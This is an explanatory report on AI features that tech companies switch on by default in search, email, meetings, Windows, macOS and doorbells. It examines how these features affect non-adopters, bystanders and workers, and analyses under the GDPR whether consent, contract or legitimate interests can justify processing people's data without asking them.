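# AI features switched on by default and what is owed to people who never opted in

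## How AI came to be switched on by default and whom it affects

A default-on AI feature runs in a product unless someone turns it off. In the past few years, software companies have added such features to search engines, email, video calls, office programs and home cameras that people already had. The features summarise, transcribe or recognise the words, images and sounds of whoever is present, or generate new material from them. Some of these people have the product but never asked for the AI, and others do not have the product at all.

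Someone who has never opened a chatbot or changed their settings can look up a bus route on Google and find an AI-written answer above the links. Google added these answers, called AI Overviews, in 2024, and they appear automatically on every device, according to Common Sense Media's *How to Help Kids Stay Safe with Google's AI Search* (2026). Users cannot turn them off. Google's help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, describes them as a core feature of Search and offers only a filter for web links, which users can select after running a search.

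Next she opens an email thread with her brother about their mother's care. A summary of his messages and hers appears at the top. She can turn it off, but Google's *Summarize an email thread with an AI Overview* explains that the same setting also removes other AI functions, such as the assistant in Gmail's side panel. Her brother, who may use a different email provider, can't change the setting in her account.

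When an employee whose company has the Business Standard plan joins a Google Meet call with two colleagues and a supplier, Meet starts taking notes. Automatic notes for meetings of three or more have been on by default on that plan and on Business Plus since September 21, 2026, according to thenote.app's *New Google Meet 'Take notes for me' settings*, a repost of a Google notice. They are off by default on Enterprise and education plans. Google's *New user controls for Take notes for me* (2026) describes a notice on the waiting screen and controls that let "eligible users" stop the notes before or during the call. Google has also built an option that requires participants to actively agree before notes begin. It is off by default, only an administrator can enable it, and Google paused its rollout in June to improve it, according to Google's *Require explicit consent for Take Notes with Gemini,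 recordings, and transcripts* (2026).

A woman walking home passes a neighbour's doorbell camera. She has no account with the manufacturer and may not notice the camera. About 18% of US adults have a smart doorbell that uses AI, according to *Americans and AI 2026*, a survey for the US polling organisation Pew Research Center (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

### AI that people go and get, and AI that arrives

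Someone who uses a chatbot seeks it out. They open the site, perhaps create an account, and type in what they want to share. They may understand little about what happens next, but the company has nothing of theirs to work on until they decide to provide it.

An AI feature added to existing software arrives in an update, without the person first deciding to use AI. They chose the product years ago for another reason, and it may already hold their letters, documents and photographs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, advises people to start by working out whether they are already using AI. Its guide, *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools*, gives the example of Grammarly, a grammar checker that slowly became an "AI-first tool" which collects and stores much of what its users type. Adobe Acrobat, once a plain PDF reader, now has features through which a user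 may accidentally send a private file to a cloud service. The Freedom of the Press Foundation has one guide for journalists on stand-alone AI tools and another on AI inside the software a newsroom already has.

Features often become the default in stages. Google first gave Gmail's summaries to paying AI subscribers, then to free users in the United States, and by June 2026 to everyone worldwide, as Android Authority's *Gmail's AI summaries are live for everyone* (2026) reports. The first users had made a clear choice by paying for the summaries, but later users received them without asking. The meeting notes followed a similar path. In February, Google (2026) announced a test of the automatic setting, on by default for organisations in an early-access programme, and seven months later the setting was on for two ordinary business plans.

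### Non-adopters, bystanders and workers

A *non-adopter* is a person who has the product but did not choose its AI feature. The woman in Ohio is a non-adopter both when she searches and when she reads her email. She can turn off the email summaries if she gives up some other functions, but no one outside Google can turn off AI Overviews.

In August 2026 Google said that it had turned on Gemini, its chatbot, for many pupils who use Google Classroom. Within weeks, New York City and Los Angeles announced one-year bans on generative AI for some or all of their students. In November Google said that it would turn off Gemini and all search tools by default for schools and let administrators turn each one on. However, a school that bans AI also loses Google Search. *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey, 2026) quotes the company's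 vice president for education as saying that "Search and AI are deeply integrated."

Although Google refuses to offer schools search without AI, Los Angeles removed AI Overviews from student devices, probably with a third-party tool, and Fairfax County in Virginia reportedly wrote plug-ins that do the same. Summaries can therefore be hidden from pupils, though Google's servers may still generate them. Hundreds of Google employees have petitioned the company to change its policy. Google's reason for refusing is uncertain. Tracy Pizzo, a former employee, suggested a legal motive to NPR. She said a court had just dismissed publishers' antitrust suits after treating Search and its AI as one product, and an off switch for schools would be evidence that they are two. The antitrust experts NPR consulted were not entirely convinced but did not rule it out (*Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free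 schools?*, 2026). Google says it wants to give school leaders control over AI in their classrooms.

A *bystander* is a person who does not use the product but whose words, image or data its AI feature processes. The brother is a bystander when his sister's email account summarises his messages, and so is anyone who walks past the doorbell. If there is an off switch, the product's user controls it. Bystanders usually cannot see whether the feature is on, and their only way to refuse may be to ask the user to turn it off.

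Some people fall between these two groups. In July 2026 Meta released an image generator that let its users tag any adult's public Instagram account to put that person's likeness into a picture. Account holders who objected had to opt out, and Meta did not notify them when someone made an image, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). These people could opt out because they had Instagram accounts, but they were affected by other people's use of a different tool and had to hear about it before they could refuse. SAG-AFTRA, the largest US actors' union, published instructions for opting out. Meta withdrew the feature within days and told reporters that it had "missed the mark", according to a news story carried by Euronext.

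In this report, a *worker* is a person whose employer has the feature in the tools the job requires. An administrator controls the main setting. Workers may have a more limited control, such as a button that stops the meeting notes, but they press it in front of their manager and, unlike most consumers, cannot change to another product. This group overlaps with the others. The woman in Ohio is a non-adopter at breakfast, a worker at ten and a bystander on the way home. The supplier on the same call does not work for her company, but the company's administrator chose the settings for that supplier too.

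### The vocabulary of data protection

Many of the terms for these situations come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. *Personal data* means any information about a living person who is directly or indirectly identifiable. The brother's emails are personal data about him, and the parts describing their mother's illness are also personal data about her. *Processing* is anything done to such data, including reading, storing, deleting or summarising it, even if nobody looks at the summary.

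The *controller* is the body that decides why and how to process the data, and most of the duties fall on it. In a work meeting, the controller is usually the employer, and the software company acts on its instructions. But if the software company uses the data for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for those purposes.

A controller may process personal data only if it has one of six *legal bases*: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a public task, or *legitimate interests*. Legitimate interests permits processing without consent when the purpose is lawful, the processing is necessary for that purpose, and the person's interests do not outweigh it. Companies that have not asked for consent tend to rely on this basis.

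*Opt-in* means that a company does not use a person's data until they agree, and *opt-out* means that it uses the data until they refuse. Either can apply to one use of the data but not another, and people most often confuse use at run time with use for training. Use at run time means processing data to produce an immediate answer, as when Gmail summarises a thread, while use for training means changing a model that will later serve other people. Training has longer-lasting consequences. EFF warns that a company typically cannot remove the data's influence from a model once it has trained on them, and that in some cases a user of the model might recover the data.

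Refusing training therefore does not change run-time use or stop storage. Google keeps "temporary" Gemini chats out of training but stores them for 72 hours; ChatGPT and Claude store theirs for 30 days, according to EFF's guide. Companies have begun to offer separate controls. On November 30, 2026, Google announced a setting that lets people refuse AI training and still keep their Search, Maps and Shopping history (*We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History*, 2026). McNeal (2026), in *Google Search will let you opt out of AI training*, reports that the setting covers future activity and will reach users worldwide over the coming months. The setting does not affect the AI answers at the top of the results page.

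### Europe and the United States

EU law prohibits processing anyone's personal data without a legal basis, whether the person is a customer, an employee or a passer-by, so a company that adds an AI feature must be able to name its basis before the feature runs. US law mostly allows processing unless a specific law restricts it. Federal privacy statutes cover particular sectors, such as health care, banking and children's online services. Outside those sectors, the main constraints are wiretap laws and consumer protection law. Wiretap laws restrict the interception or recording of private conversations, and in some states require everyone's agreement. Consumer protection law forbids companies to deceive people about what they do with data. Some states have broader privacy acts, but these mainly let people refuse certain uses. EFF is still calling on state and federal lawmakers to pass comprehensive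 legislation that would minimise what AI companies collect, use and keep.

The same product can therefore behave differently on either side of the Atlantic. According to Google, the Gmail setting behind the summaries is off by default in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Japan. Google's help page does not explain why. The European defaults are what one would expect under the GDPR and the laws modelled on it, but Japan has its own statute, so the list is weak evidence of what any one law requires. It does show that Google can ship Gmail with the feature off.

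### How many people use AI, and how far they trust the companies

The Pew survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026 found that 49% use AI chatbots, compared with 33% in 2024 (the wording of the question changed in between), and that 24% use them daily. A larger share, 60%, read AI summaries in search results, and another 10% were not sure whether they did. At least 11% of adults therefore read AI summaries, which appear in search results without their seeking them out, but do not use a chatbot. The true share is probably higher.

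Trust has not risen with use. In the same survey, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same as in 2024. 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure, while 3% expected it to make it more secure. A CNN poll published the same day, reported by Good Morning America, found that 69% trust AI companies "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for users. By late June, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 9% were more excited than concerned, according to another Pew survey whose results SSRS reproduces.

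Most people who don't use chatbots seem to avoid them by choice. Six in ten non-users told Gottfried and colleagues that lack of interest was a major reason, more than cited worries about privacy or accuracy. Fewer than a third gave not knowing how to use chatbots as a major reason. About seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start within a year. These answers concern only chatbots, and someone with no interest in them may still welcome a translated web page.

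### Two starting points

Supporters of switching AI on by default argue that most people never look for new functions, so a company that waits to be asked will mainly serve the curious and the confident. The Pew figures give this some support. Three in ten adults said that chatbots help their productivity, while only 5% said that they hurt it, and a minority of non-users do not know how to begin. About three-quarters of people aged 65 and over never use a chatbot, and some of them might benefit from a summary or a transcript that they would not have set up themselves. Supporters consider an off switch enough protection for people who object.

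Opponents argue that a person's letters, face and voice are their own, so a company that uses them first and offers a way out afterwards has made a choice that wasn't its to make, even if the result is useful. CAA, a talent agency, took this position against Meta's image generator and demanded "clear, documented consent" before any third party uses a person's likeness. Bridie Lee, a campaigner with the parents' group Schools Beyond Screens LA, made the same complaint about Google and the schools. If six in ten non-users are simply not interested, switching AI on by default overrides a preference they already have.

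Both sides can cite the case of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. After a backlash over its AI plans, the company quickly released a control that turns off some or all of the AI in Firefox. In the following months, about 1% of users turned everything off and 3% turned off particular features, according to its chief executive in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* (Enzor-DeMeo, 2026). A defender of defaults will say that hardly anyone minded. Enzor-DeMeo cautions against concluding that people love AI and believes they valued being able to turn it off. We can't tell from the figures who is right, because people tend to stay with whatever is preset, and the data don't distinguish users who never opened the settings from those who did and were content.

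The Firefox figures also cover only people who had the switch. The woman in Ohio may well come to like the summaries of her brother's emails, and she can turn them off if she doesn't. Her brother doesn't receive the summaries and can't turn them off, so her liking them isn't evidence that he agreed to them.

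## Finding out what a feature does and whose data it touches

Before asking whether the law allows a feature, someone has to find out what it does. Product names are little help. "Copilot" can mean an icon on a taskbar or a system that searches a company's files, and "Gemini in Gmail" covers both a button that waits for a click and a summary that appears by itself. Six questions sort these cases out:

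1. Is the feature only installed, or does it read anything?
2. Does it run by itself, or does it wait for someone to ask?
3. Does the work happen on the person's device or on a company's server?
4. What does the feature keep, and for how long?
5. Does the company use any of the material for training?
6. Whose words, images or data does the material contain, besides the user's own?

Companies often advertise that their AI features run on the device, because less data then reaches them. Chung and Badhe (2026), in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, argue that this tells users only where the computing happens. A meeting assistant that never contacts a server can still combine a calendar, an inbox and half-finished drafts, infer something that nobody wrote down, and put it in an email. Chung and Badhe work for Google, though they criticize Google's on-device AI about as severely as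 Apple's and Microsoft's. They relied on the companies' public documents and did not test the products.

Two parts of their method are worth copying. The reviewer records the version, region, account type and settings before answering any questions, since an update can change the answers. The reviewer also gives little credit for safeguards that a company claims to have but outsiders can't inspect.

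### Gmail's smart features and Gemini

Three independent settings control the AI in Gmail, according to Google's current guide for administrators. "Smart features in Gmail, Chat and Meet" covers sorting mail into tabs, suggesting replies, finishing sentences and showing cards with travel or package details. "Smart features in Google Workspace" covers Gemini and lets Google use mail, files, chats and calendars to summarise, draft and find information. "Smart features in other Google products" passes the same material to products such as Maps and Wallet. Turning off only the Gmail, Chat and Meet setting leaves Gemini on.

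Sorting, summary cards and thread summaries run automatically, and drafting runs only on request. All of these features run on Google's servers, where the mail is already stored. Google's guide gives no storage period for what the features produce and refers readers to a separate privacy hub. Other people wrote most of the mail in an inbox, so nearly every use of these features processes a bystander's data.

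Google's regional defaults are off in much of Europe and in Japan and on elsewhere, but administrators can change them, and users can then override the administrator's choice. The default depends on the region of the organisation that has the account. When a customer in Berlin writes to a firm in Chicago, the American default applies, and the customer won't learn this from the firm's reply.

### Windows: the Copilot app and Recall

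In June 2026 Microsoft resumed installing its Microsoft 365 Copilot app automatically on Windows computers that have the Microsoft 365 desktop programs. The rollout was scheduled for mid-June to mid-July, according to a notice to administrators that Microsoft (2025) first posted in September 2025 and has revised five times. The app installs without any action by the user unless an administrator opts out. Microsoft exempts customers in the European Economic Area (EEA), but not those in the UK, Switzerland and Japan, which Google groups with the EEA for Gmail.

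A feature can be installed without yet reading anything. Nothing in Microsoft's notice suggests that the Copilot app goes through documents before someone opens it, so finding the new icon gives an employee no reason to think that Copilot has read her files. The Copilot built into Word, Excel and Outlook is separate. Windows Latest points out that blocking Copilot inside the Office programs does not stop the app from installing. Copilot also still shows up in Word and Excel after a user uninstalls the app, according to Consumer Reports' *How to Turn Off AI Tools Like Gemini, Apple Intelligence, Copilot*.

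Microsoft told administrators that it had identified no compliance considerations and that they should review the change as appropriate for their own organisation. That review matters more than Microsoft's finding, because the notice covers the installation, while what Copilot can reach once people start using it depends on the organisation's licences and file permissions.

Microsoft announced Recall on May 20, 2024, for Copilot+ PCs, a new class of Windows computer with a chip for running AI models. Recall takes a picture of the screen every few seconds, then extracts and indexes the text so that the owner can later search for anything they have seen. Microsoft planned to ship it on June 18, switched on unless the owner turned it off.

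Security researchers examined an early version and found the extracted text in an ordinary database that other software running under the owner's account could read. On June 7, eighteen days after the announcement, Microsoft reversed the default so that Recall would stay off unless the owner chose it during setup. Opening it would also require Windows Hello, which signs people in by face, fingerprint or PIN. Six days later Microsoft pulled Recall from the June launch and planned to give it to volunteer testers first. In September 2024 it described a redesign that encrypted the snapshots, processed them in a protected part of the computer's memory and let owners remove the feature. Testers received Recall that November, and Microsoft made it generally available in April 2025.

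Recall is now opt-in. Microsoft says that it stores and analyses snapshots locally, without using the cloud, as Chung and Badhe record in their audit. They list several related functions whose data follows different routes, including requests for information about web pages, screenshots that users attach to feedback, and Copilot. They could not tell from Microsoft's documents whether Recall notifies users when it makes the web-page requests.

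The reversal protected PC owners who would have had Recall turned on by default, but it did much less for the people who write to them. Recall takes snapshots of whatever is on the screen, including messages from other people. If the brother from the earlier example writes about their mother's care and his sister opens the message on a PC with Recall running, his words become part of her searchable history. Deleting the message later, or setting it to disappear, doesn't remove the snapshot. She can filter out particular apps and websites, but he can't see whether she has.

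The encrypted messaging service Signal responded in May 2025 by blocking screenshots of its Windows app by default, which keeps its conversations out of Recall unless the recipient changes the setting. For everything else, the sender depends on the computer's owner to keep it out of Recall or delete it. Even a cooperative owner may find deletion difficult, because the snapshot, the extracted text, the search index and any summary are separate records. Chung and Badhe would want Microsoft to show that deleting a snapshot also removes the other records.

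### Apple Intelligence in macOS 27

Apple Intelligence is Apple's name for the AI features in its operating systems. On the Mac, Apple made it opt-in in the first two versions, macOS 15.1 and 15.2, then turned it on automatically from macOS 15.3, according to *macOS Sequoia 15.3 and iOS 18.3 Enable Apple Intelligence Automatically* (2025). Owners could still turn it all off with a single switch, and UW–Madison's *Enabling or Disabling Apple Intelligence* explains that doing so also removed the AI models from the device. Apple dropped that switch in macOS 27, released in September 2026. Its guide, *Turn off and restrict access to Apple Intelligence features on Mac*, now lists separate controls for the assistant Siri AI, for summaries in Messages, Mail and notifications, and for several other functions.

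The models now stay on the disk even when the features are off, taking up about 18 GB on Heer's Mac (*Apple*, 2026). This matters little for privacy, because a stored model file does not read anyone's data. It may matter to organisations whose rules forbid generative AI on their machines, and Ben (2026), in *macOS 27*, suggests that some may stop buying Macs because of it.

Apple's software decides whether the Mac can handle each request or should send it to Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple designed to process requests without keeping them. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) tested individual features on macOS 15.4 to see which used the servers. Proofreading and rewriting stayed on the Mac. Requests to summarise a text went to Apple, as did requests from the Summarize and Smart Reply functions in Mail, but the automatic previews in the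 message list did not. The software did not show users where a request was processed, and it had no setting to keep all processing on the Mac.

Dittmar and colleagues also write that once someone enables Apple Intelligence, all their emails go to Apple's servers. The study's own results do not support this, since the automatic previews ran locally. Their list is also out of date. Image generation ran on the Mac in their test, but Apple's privacy statement of September 14, 2026 gives it as an example of work sent to the servers. Apple still has no local-only setting. In the thread *Apple Intelligence Management* on Apple's developer forum, an administrator asked whether an organisation could allow only the on-device features, and an Apple product manager replied that Apple provides no way to do so.

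Apple says that its servers delete each request after answering it and that Apple cannot read it. Dittmar and colleagues note that cryptography alone can't guarantee that a server deletes data, so the promise depends on the software running there. Apple publishes copies of that software for researchers to examine. The tests confirmed that Apple's devices use the published protocol, but they also found that access tokens meant for a single use worked two to five times and that the servers skipped a signature check. These flaws are reasons to keep testing, but they don't show that Apple stores requests. Apple has also extended the system beyond its own servers to Google Cloud, as Tsai reports in *Apple Intelligence in appleOS 27*, but the macOS 27 guide to Apple's privacy protections still describes only servers with Apple chips.

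Since September 14, Apple has asked people who enable Siri AI for permission to train its models on what they say and type to Siri. The screen offers two choices, "Share Audio and Text" or "Not Now". *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models* (Tsai, 2026) collects the reports on this change, including Apple's acknowledgement that human reviewers may see the data. Users can withdraw permission later, according to AppleInsider's *How to make sure that Apple won't use your Siri AI data*.

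The material also involves people other than the one who gives that permission. Siri AI can search messages, emails and photos, according to Apple (2026). Klosowski (2026) warns in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI* that the contents of a secure messaging app may therefore leave the device without the user's knowledge. In October Apple added a setting to iOS 27.2, its iPhone software, that lets users exclude apps from Siri AI, but the sender of a message has no say in it, as with Recall's filters.

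In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, for its decision to withhold Siri AI from iPhones and iPads in the EU. The same announcement made Siri AI available to EU users on the Mac. A reviewer who took the feature's absence from EU iPhones for a privacy default would be mistaken.

### AI summaries in Google Search

AI Overviews, which users cannot turn off, run on Google's servers. They use the search query and public web pages, so they process data about a bystander when someone searches for a neighbour by name or when a summarised page is about a living person.

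For personal accounts, the setting for smart features in other Google products also enables "Personal Intelligence" in Search, according to Google's guide. A search can then draw on the user's mail, including messages from other people, which increases the number of people affected. AI Overviews and Personal Intelligence appear on the same results page, but whether they use other people's data is a separate question for each.

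Google offers AI Overviews even in places where it leaves Gmail's features off. AI Overviews launched in the UK and Japan in August 2024, and in Switzerland and several EU countries, including Germany and Spain, in March 2025.

### The answers side by side

| | Gmail smart features and Gemini | Recall | Microsoft 365 Copilot app | Apple Intelligence in macOS 27 | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
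| Reads content? | Yes, when on | Yes, when on | Not by being installed | Yes, when a feature runs | Yes: the search and web pages |
| Runs unasked? | Sorting and summaries do; drafting waits | Yes, once the owner turns it on | Installs itself; Copilot waits for a request | Some summaries do; writing tools wait | Yes |
| Where? | Google's servers | On the PC; some related functions go online | Microsoft's servers, once in use | On the Mac or on a server; the software decides | Google's servers |
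| What does it keep? | No period in Google's settings guide | Snapshots, text and index, until deletion | The installation notice does not cover this | Servers keep nothing, according to Apple | The search, if the account saves history |
| Training? | Not for Gemini, according to Google | Snapshots stay on the PC, according to Microsoft | The installation notice does not cover this | Siri audio and text, if the user opts in | Google has announced a setting to refuse it |
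| Who else is in it? | Everyone who writes to the user | Anyone whose words or image reach the screen | Colleagues and correspondents, once in use | People in messages, mail and photos | People named in searches or on web pages |
| Default in the EEA | Off | Off | Not installed automatically | Built in; Siri AI available on Macs | On where offered |
| Default in the UK and Switzerland | Off | Off | Installed | Built in where available | On |
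| Default in Japan | Off | Off | Installed | Built in where available | On |
| Default elsewhere | On | Off | Installed | Built in where available | On where offered |

Gmail's regional defaults here are those that Google states for organisations. The entries on storage and training rest mostly on the companies' word.

### How people get the answers wrong

In November 2025 several outlets reported that Google had begun training its AI on people's Gmail. A typical article, Windows Report's *Google is Quietly Letting Gmail Read Your Emails for AI Training*, relied on an article by the security company Malwarebytes and on screenshots a user had posted on X. It told readers to turn off Gmail's smart features to stop the training. The screenshots showed that the features were on, but not what Google did with the mail.

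The settings were also older than the reports. Google's *Turn on or off Gmail, Chat, and Meet smart features and personalization*, as it stood in September 2025, already covered inbox tabs, suggested replies and summary cards. Google lists only uses at run time, both there and in its current guide, and asks people to agree to personalisation without mentioning training Gemini. Some accounts had the features off, which could be due to a gradual rollout, as Windows Report inferred, or to regional defaults or people's own earlier choices.

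Google told reporters that the claims were misleading, that it had not changed anyone's settings and that it does not use Gmail content to train its Gemini model. Malwarebytes then corrected its article and said it had misunderstood new wording around the settings. Windows Report's version still included the claim in March 2026.

On this evidence, the claim about Gemini was wrong. Google's denial covers only Gemini, not the smaller models that sort mail or finish sentences. The reports also contained a real grievance, which the word "training" obscured. In regions where the settings are on by default, Google's software was reading people's mail to provide features that many of them had never chosen. A lawsuit filed the same month accused Google of turning on Gemini in Gmail without consent.

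The macOS 27 dispute was similar. On September 22, 2026, the blogger David Bushell wrote that macOS 15.3 had a feature that sent personal data to Apple every 15 minutes, that he had turned it off, and that Apple had now removed the switch. He was referring to the Apple Intelligence Report, a log that shows users which requests their Mac has already sent to Private Cloud Compute. The 15 minutes is the period the log covers. A commenter on the forum Hacker News pointed this out, but the claim kept spreading. Michael Tsai, a blogger who follows Apple closely, quoted it on October 1 and corrected it the next day.

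In that correction in *I Said No and Apple Said Yes*, Tsai (2026) accepts that turning off the report adds no privacy, except from someone who opens the file on the Mac itself, and says Apple's explanation of the report was confusing. But he rightly thinks the error leaves Bushell's main complaint intact. Bushell had turned Apple Intelligence off, found its features on after the upgrade, and could no longer turn them all off at once or stop the Mac from using Apple's servers. Apple's guides confirm that there is no single switch, and its product manager's reply confirms that there is no local-only setting.

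Bushell would also have lost his best evidence if he had turned the report off. Anyone who wants to know what a Mac sends can set the report to cover seven days, use the features as usual and export the file. An empty file proves little on the default setting, which covers only the last 15 minutes.

Few other products offer such a log. For products without one, Chung and Badhe propose planting a made-up phrase in material the feature is not supposed to use, such as a private email, and checking whether it turns up in the feature's answers or actions. If the phrase appears, the feature has exceeded the limits its maker set. If it doesn't, the feature may still have read the email and left the phrase out.

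## Finding a legal basis when nobody was asked

A company that knows what data its feature reads must still show that it has a legal basis for reading it. Of the GDPR's six legal bases, private companies can rarely rely on a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life or a public task. In practice, they choose among consent, contract and legitimate interests.

An invented case helps to test all three. Suppose that the woman from Ohio lives in Lyon and her brother in Lille. Her email provider has turned on automatic summaries for all its French customers, and the summary at the top of this morning's thread covers his messages about their mother's illness. (Google leaves its own summaries off in France.)

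### Why a preset switch is not consent

Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people give it by a statement or a clear affirmative action. It isn't freely given if refusing carries a penalty, which is why employers can rarely rely on it. It isn't specific if the company treats agreement to one purpose as agreement to another. The controller must be able to prove that the person agreed, and must make withdrawing as easy as agreeing.

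In *Planet49* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, applied this definition to a preset choice. Planet49, a German online gaming company, had run a lottery in 2013 with two checkboxes under the entry form. Entrants had to tick the one that allowed sponsors to advertise to them. The other, which let an analytics service track them across advertisers' websites, was already ticked. Anyone who didn't want the tracking had to notice the box and untick it.

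The Court ruled that a pre-ticked box the user must clear does not produce valid consent. The judges reasoned that someone who leaves the tick in place may never have read the text beside it. Consent must also be specific, so pressing the button to enter the lottery was not consent to tracking, according to the Court's press release, *Storing cookies requires internet users' active consent* (2019). The case concerned cookies, but the GDPR's preamble rules out "silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity" as consent for any processing.

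A setting that is on by default is equivalent to a pre-ticked box, only less visible, so the provider in Lyon does not have the woman's consent. She would not give it by clicking "Got it" on a banner with no other button, or by continuing to use her inbox. The provider could easily ask her by showing a sample summary and two equally prominent buttons. Her consent would still be doubtful if refusing also turned off unrelated functions, as turning off the summaries does in Gmail.

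Her brother's consent is much harder to get because he doesn't know that the feature exists. In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), who work for the AI company Hugging Face, point out that consent works only when people know that someone is using their data. They also note that European law has offered legal grounds other than consent since at least 1995. The lack of his consent therefore doesn't by itself make the use of his data unlawful.

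### Why a contract covers so little

Companies often argue that a feature is part of the service the customer signed up for. The Court of Justice narrowed this argument in July 2023, in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*. Meta had collected data about Facebook's users from its other services and from outside websites and apps, and linked the data to their accounts. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ordered it to stop doing so without consent.

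The Court held that a contract justifies such processing only if the processing is "objectively indispensable" to what the contract promises, meaning the company could not deliver the main service without it (*CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*, 2023, published by FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency). Meta had argued that users wanted personalised content. The judges accepted that personalisation was useful, but a social network can run without it, as the law firm Matheson explains in *CJEU ruling on the intersection of data protection and competition law*.

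This works against AI features added to existing products. The provider in Lyon delivered mail for years without summarising it, which is good evidence that summaries are not indispensable. Calling them a "core feature" in the terms of service doesn't change what the service can do without them. The result is different for someone who signs up for a summarising tool or types a question into a chatbot, because the company can't provide what they asked for without processing the text.

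The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, welcomed the judgment. It had long maintained that the contract basis covers only data processing that is objectively necessary to perform the contract, according to the statement in SCL's *CJEU rules that a national competition authority can find when examining an*. This basis also covers only people who are party to the contract, so it could never cover the brother, who has no agreement with his sister's provider.

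### What data protection by default forbids

Article 25(2) of the GDPR seems the obvious provision to use against default-on features. It requires controllers to process, by default, only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. The duty covers how much data they collect, how far they process it, how long they keep it and who can access it. They may not make a person's data accessible to an indefinite number of people unless that person takes a step to allow it.

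Article 25(2) allows some optional features to be on by default. It limits default processing to the data needed for a purpose, and the controller chooses that purpose. If the provider's purpose is to summarise threads, it needs to read them. The article then adds little, and the question is again whether the provider had a legal basis for summarising threads without being asked.

The article is more effective against processing that a feature doesn't need. A provider that summarises a thread does not need to keep the summary for a year, pass it to a maps app or train a model on it. Each of these serves a different purpose, so the default must exclude it unless the provider can justify it separately. Similarly, a meeting tool that sends its notes to everyone on the invitation, including people who didn't attend, gives more people access than necessary.

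Regulators have acted most clearly where default settings exposed people to strangers. In September 2023, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €345 million, partly because the company had made children's accounts public by default.

For workplace software, this duty usually falls on the employer. Under the Board's guidelines on Article 25, organisations that use off-the-shelf software should switch off functions for which they have no legal basis, so an administrator can't answer a complaint by saying that the setting came from Microsoft or Google.

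### Legitimate interests, tested on one email

Most companies that did not ask for consent end up relying on legitimate interests. The controller must prove that it has a legitimate interest, that the processing is necessary for that interest, and that the interests and rights of the people affected do not override it. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* the Court added that Meta must have told users which interest it was pursuing, and that the processing had to be strictly necessary for that interest.

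**The account holder.** The provider's interest must be lawful, definite and real. It may be commercial. In October 2024 the Court of Justice accepted that a Dutch tennis association's interest in selling members' details to sponsors could in principle qualify. An interest in "helping customers get through long threads" qualifies. "Improving our services with AI" is too vague to test, since nobody could work out what processing it requires.

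Necessity is harder to establish. The test, in paragraph 108 of the judgment that FRA reproduces, is whether less restrictive means could reasonably achieve the interest just as effectively. A button marked "Summarise" is the obvious alternative here. The woman gets the same summary when she wants one, and the software reads only the threads she picks. The provider could also ask every customer once at the top of the inbox, which would meet its likely objection that most customers never find such buttons. The Court made a similar suggestion in the tennis case, where it said the association could have asked its members first.

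Asking people first almost certainly produces fewer users than a default does. But if the provider gives this as its reason for not asking, its interest changes from helping customers who want summaries to having as many people as possible use them. That second interest belongs mostly to the provider, and it will count for less when weighed against the privacy of people's letters.

That balance depends heavily on what the woman could reasonably expect. She knows that her provider stores her mail, sorts it and checks it for spam. A summary that only she sees goes a little further. The harm is small if the provider deletes its working copies at once and lets no employee read them, and larger if a faulty summary leads her to miss the date of her mother's operation. The provider would have a stronger case if it gave her some weeks' notice and an off switch that disabled no other features, and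 it might well pass the balancing test. It would probably still fail the necessity test, because it could so easily have asked her.

Suppose a woman presses a button to summarise an email thread that includes messages from her brother. The GDPR lets the provider, as controller, rely on a third party's legitimate interest, and she has a strong interest in understanding her own mail. Necessity is easy to show because the software can't summarise the thread without using her brother's words. He sent the messages for her to read, and he could have expected her to give a friend the gist of them. If the provider keeps nothing and builds no profile of him, the balance between her interests and his favours allowing the summary.

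If nobody pressed a button to request the summary, the provider can no longer say that she asked for it. It processes her brother's account of their mother's illness even though she may never read the result. He received no notice, cannot switch the feature off, and would have no way of finding out that it ran. The case for processing his data is weaker than if she had asked, although the summary may be identical.

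The default therefore matters to people who will never see the setting. The sister's choice supplies an interest that can justify using her brother's messages, although it doesn't count as his consent. Her choice helps much less if the provider wants to train a model on his messages, because she doesn't need that training to read her mail and he had no reason to expect it.

### Illness in the message, and the secrecy of mail

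The email is about someone's health. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing health data, as well as data about matters such as religion, political opinions, ethnic origin and sexual orientation, unless a listed exception applies. Legitimate interests is not one of the exceptions. They do include explicit consent and data that the person has manifestly made public, but the mother, who isn't on the thread, has neither agreed nor published anything.

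She doesn't have to be a customer for Article 9 to apply. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court held that it covers sensitive information about anyone, whether or not they use the network. The Court added that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition.

Taken literally, this would make automatic summaries unlawful in nearly every inbox. It would also create legal problems for spam filters and mail search, which have run for decades. A provider has a stronger defence when the user asks for the summary, because the GDPR exempts purely personal activities and the provider can argue that it is only carrying out her instructions. A provider that decided to summarise everyone's mail can't easily make that argument, because it is pursuing its own purpose.

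Article 5(1) of the ePrivacy Directive, a separate EU law on electronic communications, also requires member states to prohibit anyone other than the users from storing, intercepting or surveilling communications without the consent of "the users concerned". This rule has applied to webmail and messaging services since December 2020. A company can't rely on legitimate interests instead of this consent.

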